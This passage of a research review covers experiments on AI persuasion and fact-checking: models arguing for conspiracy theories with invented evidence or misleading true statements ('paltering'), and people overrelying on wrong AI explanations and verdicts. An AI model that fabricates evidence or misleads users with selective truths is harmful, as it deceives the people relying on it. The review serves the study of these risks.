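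The studies had no control group. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier experiments, including a 2024 paper in the journal *Science*, had found almost no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic with an AI. *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to that paper because of a data error. Its authors found the error themselves and say the main conclusion still holds, according to Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026). A control group would show more precisely how much each side moved people, but answering the question twice cannot explain the gap of about 25 points between the two randomly assigned groups.

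### Trust and correction

Participants generally thought better of the AI when it argued for their theory. In the first study, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. They considered it no more biased than the AI that argued against the theory. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and 0.37 when it argued against it. The second study gave similar results, though the difference in trust was no longer significant. In one sentence about all four studies combined, the paper reports higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theory. This may be an error, since it conflicts with the abstract and discussion.

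Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible. An AI that argued against the theory challenged their views, while one that argued for it partly agreed with them. A good rating is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. People who trusted AI more at the outset also changed their beliefs more in both directions. This is better evidence that trust increases persuasion than Danry and colleagues' results, because they measured trust after the task.

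Corrections reversed the harm. After hearing arguments for a theory, participants all read a notice that the AI may have used false information, then talked to a second AI that had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government used aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation, in which GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and dropped to 10% after the correction.

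These are close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, addressed every false claim the person had just read, and included an admission that the first AI had probably misled them. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot at home usually gets no such correction. The researchers measured belief straight after the correction, so the lasting effect is unknown.

### Telling the AI to be accurate

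In the third study, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a conspiracy theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one lowered it by 11.0, about as much as before. The comparison with the earlier studies is not randomised, because the researchers recruited each sample separately. But within the third study, participants were randomly assigned to one of the two sides, and the difference between the sides is clear.

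The instruction worked in two ways. First, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it should have. It often began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Second, when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of the standard model's. The AI fact-checker rated 5.9% of its supporting claims false, down from 22.8%.

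The remaining effect shows that accurate statements can support a false conclusion. GPT-4o could pick out suspicious-looking facts, leave out their context or place two true statements side by side so that they seemed connected. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Even in the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by about 11 points. Checking each sentence of an AI's reasons is therefore not enough to show that its verdict is right.

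GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had received a similar instruction, even though its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, it tried to in about 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. As a result, belief fell by 14 points. In these conversations, 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

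These results give little reason to think that readers will reliably find the truth more persuasive. Accurate arguments had an advantage when the AI's instructions or training kept it from making things up. When it could invent evidence, people were about as easy to mislead as to inform. They had no practical way to check a dozen factual claims in the middle of a conversation.

### What people would post

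The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Five language models judged whether each post supported or opposed the theory. Here, arguments against the theories had a much larger effect than arguments for them.

Among participants who heard arguments against a theory, the percentage who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points, and the percentage who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard arguments for a theory, the percentage who would post in support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase quite reached statistical significance. Gemini produced no clear change. In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, arguments against a theory had about three times as much effect on what participants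 would post as arguments for it. Costello and colleagues give a ratio of 28 to 1 for the full sample, but that figure includes the many conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against a theory it had been told to support.

Belief moved by similar amounts in both directions, so larger changes in belief do not explain the difference. The difference also appeared among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about posting something that might be false, partly because it could damage their reputation. Someone may come to think a theory is more likely and still not want to promote it in public.

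DeVerna and colleagues' participants did not show this caution. ChatGPT's wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered their belief in them but not their willingness to share them. However, the tasks were quite different. These participants read a short reply and decided whether to pass on a news story, while Costello and colleagues' participants had a long conversation and wrote a post in their own words. Both experiments measured intentions to share, not actual sharing.

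## AI explanations compared with the underlying evidence

People can rarely check a persuasive chatbot's claims during the conversation, but a fact-check could show them the evidence along with the AI's conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave some people ChatGPT's explanation of whether a claim was true and others the Wikipedia passages behind it. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the claims correctly, and the people who read explanations took less than half as long. But when ChatGPT was wrong, most of the people who read its explanations agreed with it.

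GPT-3.5 generated these explanations in the summer of 2023. It also generated the fact-checks that DeVerna and colleagues tested. The study is still useful because it directly compares reading an AI's account of the evidence with reading the evidence itself.

### Five kinds of help

The 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true, and the instructions discouraged them from searching the internet. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others, using Wikipedia articles. Checking each one required at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

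The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16:

- The first group saw only the claim.
- The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant.
- The third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short paragraph of reasons.
- The fourth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation.
- The fifth saw two paragraphs by ChatGPT side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

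ChatGPT wrote all its explanations from the same ten paragraphs. Its one-sided verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% when it answered without the paragraphs.

People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. People were clearly faster with the explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with the passages. Someone who copied all of ChatGPT's verdicts without reading the reasons would have scored about 78%, so the readers' own judgment did not improve on ChatGPT's verdicts on average.

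The next table shows each group's accuracy separately for claims where ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right and claims where it was wrong. This includes groups that never saw the verdict, so each column compares people on the same kind of claim.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
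| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Case for and against | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's correct explanations raised people's accuracy by 26 points compared with no help, and its wrong ones lowered it by 14. Evidence passages helped less than explanations when ChatGPT was right, but on the claims it got wrong, people who read the passages still did slightly better than those with no help.

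People who saw explanations were 8 points more accurate than those who saw passages when ChatGPT was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. By these figures, explanations lead to better overall accuracy than passages if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, assuming people respond to a more accurate AI in the same way.

With 16 people per group, all these figures are rough. ChatGPT was wrong about only four or five of each person's 20 claims, so the last column depends on about 70 judgments per group. Si and colleagues describe the drop from 49% to 35% as significant, but their published averages and standard deviations imply that, if explanations had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. The evidence that people did worse with wrong explanations than with no help is therefore weaker than the evidence that they usually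 followed wrong explanations.

### Why people believed the wrong explanations

When participants described how they had decided, those who followed a wrong explanation most often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the errors did not make them stop and think.

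When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. One true claim, written in deliberately flowery language, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then reported that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

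Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment with 308 people. Participants agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 70% when it contradicted itself. In one inconsistent explanation, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained such a contradiction, and readers would not have this clue at all if an AI system's wrong explanations were always consistent.

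People's own knowledge was less reliable. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants who rejected a correct explanation most often relied on what they thought they knew, or guessed. One participant wrongly accepted a claim about a music room for well-behaved prisoners at Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour.

### The case for and against, side by side

Si and colleagues tested whether two-sided explanations would reduce overreliance on ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people agreed with it 65% of the time after a one-sided explanation and 44% after a two-sided one. But two-sided explanations also lowered people's accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT had got right. Both changes were statistically significant.

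A two-sided explanation helps when the argument for the wrong answer is visibly worse. In arguing against the Neptune claim, ChatGPT treated proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had been there, and stated that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". In other cases, it could not argue for its assigned side and agreed with the other paragraph. Participants gave this agreement as their reason in 27% of the analysed responses, and the relative strength of the two arguments in 42%.

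But ChatGPT could also make a good case for a false claim. One claim correctly credited the baseball manager Joe Torre with 2,326 wins but wrongly ranked him third in history. ChatGPT's paragraph supporting the claim repeated that he was third, its paragraph opposing the claim put him fifth, and readers had no way to tell which was right. Someone who saw only ChatGPT's correct verdict could have accepted it.

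Two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right, so they would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. It was right 78% of the time. Weighting the results by that rate gives an overall accuracy of about 69% with two-sided explanations, compared with 74% with one-sided ones. The two-sided version both added an opposing argument and removed the AI's overall verdict, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

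Later experiments replaced the two paragraphs with a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after an exchange with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

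Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates, with a gain of about seven points in both groups of participants. After sessions with a single adviser, average accuracy barely changed (61% to 60%) because two large, opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Combining the detailed results shows that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. These final scores are close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found with written explanations.

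Debate does better than the single adviser partly because researchers give that adviser the wrong side half the time. They do this to learn whether people can supervise an AI system that may be misleading them. On the same figures, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have produced better judgments than the debate. The comparison is therefore too favourable to debate when applied to a fact-checker that is usually right.

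*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions on little-known science and technology. The share of people who answered correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (53 of 92) among those who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. The debate group's gain was statistically significant, but the group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be a return to chance. Its final score is also not clearly better than guessing. The result modestly supports two-sided arguments, but it doesn't show that they would beat a mostly accurate verdict.

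### Links that few people open

Passages protected people from ChatGPT's errors in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but those participants were not given a verdict. Most AI products give an answer with links to sources. Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement with difficult factual questions. Each participant saw right and wrong answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

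| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is why people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones when the answers came without links or explanations. People agreed more often with the right answers only when Theta included links. Links alone reduced overreliance the most, and adding an explanation undid much of the benefit.

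Participants opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the type of answer, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly, so the gap does not show how much reading the links helped. The links were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

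*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) also found low use of links in a comparison of several chatbots. Users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Most satisfaction scores were still high, including for systems with less accurate references.

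Selecting the relevant passages for readers can make checking easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were faster than people who had the whole article, and about as accurate. AI explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. The explanations came from a newer model than GPT-3.5, but the researchers had told it to justify every answer, right or wrong, which a real fact-checker would not do.

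### Evidence beside the verdict

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. The 208 participants saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites and had five minutes for each. The AI system judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score, and participants could click on two boxes to read the extracts behind the verdict. The extracts did not name their sources, but the researchers asked participants to assume that these were reasonably reliable.

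The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. Four of the AI's eight verdicts were right and four were wrong, and each set included two with high certainty and two with low certainty.

Warren and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, not whether the claim was true. They changed the question because, in an earlier trial that asked for a true or false answer, people concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The new question measures reliance directly, but it can't measure how well people would have judged the claims themselves.

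People used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. If declining a wrong prediction counts as a correct decision, they decided correctly about 69% of the time. The type of explanation made no significant difference:

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% |
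| None | 73% | 36% |

Warren and colleagues had expected that explaining why the AI was uncertain would reduce overreliance. The group that saw these explanations did rely on wrong verdicts least often, but it also relied on correct verdicts least often, and some participants found the explanations contradictory or confusing.

Participants used the evidence far more than in the experiments with links. About 64% opened both extracts for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants, who could choose more than one basis for a decision, reported basing 68% of their decisions on the evidence, 52% on the explanation, 41% on the verdict, 31% on the certainty score and 20% on their own knowledge. They probably used the evidence more because the text was one click away and because the task asked them to imagine that they were responsible for publishing the assessment.

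### Where the two fact-checking studies agree

Both studies suggest that people partly rely on explanations instead of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, 83% of people without an explanation opened every extract, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had only an explanation took less than half as long as those who had passages. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they read the passages, but they were right about only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. The improvement from 35% to 43% was not significant in Si and colleagues' own test, although they list this combination among the methods that significantly reduced overreliance.

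Participants in both studies also used contradictions to catch the AI's mistakes. Seeing the evidence let them notice when an explanation contradicted its source, as well as when it contradicted itself. One of Warren and colleagues' participants wrote that the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic".

Si and colleagues found that explanations greatly increased overreliance, while Warren and colleagues found no such effect. Much of the difference may come from the comparison groups. In Si and colleagues' study, participants who saw no explanation saw no verdict either, while everyone in Warren and colleagues' later study saw a verdict. The later result shows only that adding reasons to a verdict did little further harm when people could easily read the evidence. Danry and colleagues found that reasons made wrong verdicts on headlines more persuasive, but their participants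 had no source text to consult.

Warren and colleagues also gave every group access to the evidence, so their experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned links, so their study is better for estimating that effect.

The wrong verdicts in *Show me the evidence* were also fairly easy to catch, because the extracts often contained the answer. For example, the AI rated as true the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but one extract included the words "not all tea bags". In its explanation, the AI accurately quoted the same extract on how common plastic is in tea bags but left those words out. In a real search, the decisive sentence may be hard to find in a long article or missing altogether. Even in Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

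### The effect of the certainty score

People used the AI's prediction 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. This 16-point difference is statistically significant, but the score may not have caused it. Everyone saw the same score for a given claim, such as 73% for the tea bag verdict. The four high-certainty claims may have differed from the four low-certainty ones in other ways, such as how plausible they sounded or how clear their extracts were. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to show different people the same claim and verdict with different scores.

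In this experiment, the certainty score also did not predict accuracy. By design, the AI was right about two of the four high-certainty claims and two of the four low-certainty ones, so trusting the confident verdicts more did not help people avoid the wrong ones.

The low scores were confusing. The AI gave a verdict of "false", with 31% certainty, on the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The instructions described the score as the AI's confidence that its verdict was correct. Taken literally, a score of 31% would mean that the verdict was more likely wrong than right, even though the extracts clearly contradicted the claim. The researchers had calculated the scores from how the model spread its probability over three possible answers: true, false and not enough information.

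People disagree about what an AI's confidence percentage means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some of the eight participants took it as the chance that the whole answer was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

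## A chatbot that searches the web before giving its verdict

The chatbots that He, Horne and Nevo built for their July 2026 paper could search the web and were far more accurate than the GPT-3.5 fact-checks in the earlier experiments. In two studies with 705 people in the United States, the chatbots' correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones. Wrong verdicts had the opposite effect. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as confirming it would have raised trust.

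### Two chatbots and 132 headlines

Each chatbot could run up to three searches per round of conversation before replying with its verdict and sources. The researchers made one chatbot left-leaning and the other right-leaning by restricting the news outlets each could use. Both also had to cite an independent fact-checker such as Snopes whenever possible, so they could reach the same verdict from the same article.

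The headlines were all about politics and no more than six months old. The false ones came from fact-checking organisations, as did 38% of the true ones. The other true headlines were from ordinary Reuters and Associated Press stories. A separate group of 356 people rated how good or bad each story would be for Democrats and Republicans if it were true. The researchers dropped the politically neutral headlines and drew 33 from each of four groups: true left-leaning, true right-leaning, false left-leaning and false right-leaning.

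In study 1, just over 400 people used both chatbots, and the order made no difference. In study 2, roughly 290 people chose one chatbot from a menu that gave examples of each one's news outlets, and used it for all eight of their headlines. Most liberals (89%) and moderates (75%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, while most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a similar split among users of X, with Republicans more likely to ask Grok for fact-checks and Democrats more likely to ask Perplexity.

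### How often the chatbots were right

The ranges below cover both studies.

| Chatbot | True headlines labelled correctly | False headlines labelled correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left-leaning | 88–91% | 90–91% |
| Right-leaning | 80–86% | 85–91% |

The largest improvement over the GPT-3.5 fact-checks that DeVerna and colleagues tested was on true headlines.

The test was easier than it may look because fact-checkers had already covered every false headline and more than a third of the true ones. A chatbot instructed to consult fact-checkers could therefore often look up the answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose chatbots may be right less often.

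*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* suggests how much a chatbot's accuracy depends on finding the right page. Models had to reproduce the ratings of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which uses a six-point scale. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with each rating counting equally. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles added another 0.16. With search alone, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in only 46% of its replies, although all those articles were online. Two Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source.

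### Changes in trust

The next table shows the average change in participants' trust from before the conversation to after it.

| Headline | Verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| True | Right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | Right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The five-point scale allows a change of at most four points, so a one-point change is large. "Unverifiable" verdicts also tended to lower trust, though less consistently.

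Participants were less swayed when the chatbot wrongly called a false headline true than when it wrongly called a true headline false. Some of the false headlines may have remained hard to believe even after the chatbot endorsed them. The limits of the rating scale are unlikely to explain the difference, because participants trusted the false headlines less to begin with, which left those ratings more room to rise.

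The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain because the chatbots made few mistakes. The published test statistics imply that study 1 included roughly 140 wrong verdicts on true headlines and 130 on false ones, compared with about 1,400 right verdicts on each. For study 2, they imply only about 50 wrong verdicts on true headlines and 75 on false ones, and the 0.27-point rise in trust in false headlines was barely significant (p = 0.047).

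### The break-even point

These figures show how accurate a chatbot must be before it improves trust on average. Leave undecided verdicts aside, and let *a* be the share of the remaining verdicts that are right. In study 1, the average change in trust in true headlines was 0.93 points for a right verdict and −0.96 for a wrong one, so trust rises on average if

0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*) > 0, which means *a* > 0.96 ÷ (0.93 + 0.96) ≈ 51%.

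Trust in false headlines falls on average if

0.78*a* − 0.45(1 − *a*) > 0, which means *a* > 0.45 ÷ (0.78 + 0.45) ≈ 37%.

The same calculation for study 2 gives 48% for true headlines and 24% for false ones. Both chatbots were well above all four thresholds.

But the thresholds are so low that a chatbot could meet them and still be an unreliable fact-checker. Based on the figures from study 1, a chatbot that endorsed six out of ten false headlines would still slightly reduce average trust in false headlines, because its four correct verdicts would lower trust more than its six mistakes would raise it.

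Individual mistakes also do harm even when the average effect is positive. If a chatbot checks 100 true headlines and gets 90 right, average trust rises by 0.74 points, but trust in the ten it calls false drops by almost a full point. If one of those ten is the story about free school lunches, a parent who asks about it is worse off than if they had never asked, even though the chatbot got the other 90 right.

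He and colleagues found that the chatbots were highly consistent when different users asked about the same headline. So when a chatbot is wrong about a story, most people who ask about it get the same wrong verdict, and their mistakes don't cancel out.

### When errors cluster on certain topics

The break-even calculation uses one accuracy figure for all claims. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 true headlines are about familiar topics, where the chatbot is right 95% of the time, and 100 are breaking news, where it is right 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, and average trust in the headlines rises by 0.73 points. But trust in the breaking stories falls by 0.20 points, because the chatbot's accuracy on them is below the 51% break-even threshold. Someone who uses it mainly for breaking news would trust accurate reports less.

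Real chatbots have weak spots like this. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Average accuracy was 89% to 91% in five of the regional news services but 79% in Hindi, where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. More than 70% of all errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source. When a chatbot found the right page, it could usually extract the answer.

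The wording of the question mattered even more. Models that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% when the researchers added a false detail to the question. This weakness is worrying in a fact-checker because people who half believe a false story may ask about it as if it were true.

Breaking news is difficult for chatbots to check, partly because there may be no fact-check to find. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. In five months it identified 39 major errors, many of them about AI-generated images or old footage with a new caption. Grok, for example, described a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks on Israel. The models often gave the right answer once Full Fact's article was online, but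 some repeated the mistake, and Grok replaced one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with another.

Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so readers cannot work out an error rate from the 39 errors. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI made a similar point about access and added that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

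Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks of daily questions to leading models. Many of the answers were accurate, but several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Search can even introduce a falsehood. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek falsely claimed that more than a third of the population had signed, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This does not seem typical of how chatbots handle propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states, though AI summaries in search results did so less reliably.

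### Political leaning

Participants generally noticed which way each chatbot leaned, but this had little effect on how much they followed it. In study 1, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot's intended leaning matched the participant's. When one matched and one mismatched conversation are paired at random, the matched one has the larger rating change only 11 percentage points more often than it has the smaller one. He et al. consider this difference negligible.

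Participants also placed themselves and each chatbot on seven-point political scales, and the researchers used the gap between the two positions as the participant's political distance from that chatbot. They calculated distance from each headline in the same way, using the earlier ratings of which party it favoured. In study 1, distance from the chatbot reduced the rise in trust only for true headlines that were also far from the participant's politics.

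For a true headline at distance *h*, each extra point of political distance between the user and the chatbot changes the estimated effect on trust in the regression by 0.099 − 0.051*h*. At a headline distance of four, that is about −0.1, so a chatbot three points away from the user would raise trust by about 0.3 points less than one that shared the user's politics. This difference is a third of the average gain from a correct verdict, so political distance may matter in the most hostile pairings. But when the researchers compared groups directly, the only reliable difference was between moderately distant and very distant chatbots, and they found no such pattern for false headlines.

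The distance scores also have a weakness, because participants rated the chatbots' politics after using them. Someone who disliked a verdict may have decided for that reason that the chatbot was biased.

The paper states that in study 2, trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the participant's politics. But the variable is defined as distance and its coefficient is positive (0.157), which means trust fell less for headlines that were further from the participant's politics. This may be because participants already had little trust in those headlines.

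He and colleagues suggest that people tend to see AI as objective. Another possible reason is that the two chatbots were not very different. Both had to cite fact-checkers and usually gave the correct verdict, and neither argued for a party.

A direct accusation of bias has a larger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of economists' consensus view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was slanted against their party. Some of these participants also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a picture of him with a politician from the other party.

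Belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the stronger warning. Participants given the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more. A general notice that AI can be biased and is not a definitive source of truth made no detectable difference.

DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, so their experiment is better evidence that perceived bias reduces persuasion. But they told people outright that the AI was slanted against them, while He and colleagues' participants had to work out a chatbot's politics from its answers and sources. The topics also differed, and a long-held view of taxes may be easier to defend than a first impression of a headline. Even after the stronger warning, ChatGPT kept about 72% of its effect.

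Experiments with simpler labels also suggest that the verdict matters more than the fact-checker's politics. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) showed 216 people warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" or a "Blue Fact-Checker". Both reduced belief in false headlines. Conservatives responded especially well when the liberal fact-checker rejected a story that favoured liberals, perhaps because it had no obvious motive for rejecting it.

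In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants rated the accuracy of headlines that carried ChatGPT's accuracy labels. The labels' effect varied with people's politics, and this variation was statistically significant but tiny, judging by the published test statistics. The labels explained about a third of the variation in accuracy ratings that other measured factors did not account for, while the interaction between label and political leaning explained less than 1%.

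### Drift, duration and wording

No group in He and colleagues' studies rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so some of the change in trust could have come from thinking again. If a second look alone lowers trust by 0.1 points, the chatbot's own effect on trust in false headlines in study 1 would be −0.68 points for right verdicts and +0.55 for wrong ones. The break-even accuracy would then rise from 37% to 45% for false headlines and fall from 51% to 46% for true ones.

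The thresholds are therefore rough, but the main result is more secure. Drift that affects all ratings equally cannot explain why trust in true headlines rose after a correct verdict and fell after a wrong one. The headlines that the chatbots got wrong may have been unusual in some way, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fall of almost a full point.

Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. A month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people learn to judge news for themselves. Its 67 participants were on average 21% more accurate while an AI system was helping them, but by week four their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. This gives reason to doubt that the benefits carry over to headlines people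 never check, but it does not show how their trust in the headlines they did check changes over time.

He and colleagues also did not vary how confident the verdicts sounded. The chatbots had to open with a single word, so a "False" based on three published fact-checks looked the same as a "False" based on one misread article. The rest of each reply varied between conversations, but not in a way that allows a fair comparison of cautious and confident wording. The studies therefore cannot show whether "probably false" would have done less harm when the chatbots got true headlines wrong, or how much less it would have helped when they got false headlines right.

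## Fluent and conversational answers that are wrong

Chatbots usually write just as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, in which some participants had access to AI answers that were nearly always wrong. These participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" and felt much more confident, although they got fewer questions right. The researchers did not vary how the AI wrote. In a separate experiment on false health advice, people trusted a chatty assistant more than a plainer one that made the same claims.

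### Film details that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know something. They needed an unreliable adviser, because someone who has just received a reliable answer has no reason to keep saying "I don't know". They therefore used six questions about small visual details in films, which online text rarely mentions. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. For example, Asenath's pet in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams* is a cat, but the AI's answers were a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

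Participants typed their own answers and could always decline to give one. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI. In study 1a, the AI answered live and failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later studies, participants saw one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random. They could choose whether to look at the AI's answer in every study except study 4, where it appeared automatically.

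In studies 2 to 4, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The table shows how often people declined to answer and how often they were right. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know", and tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
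|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
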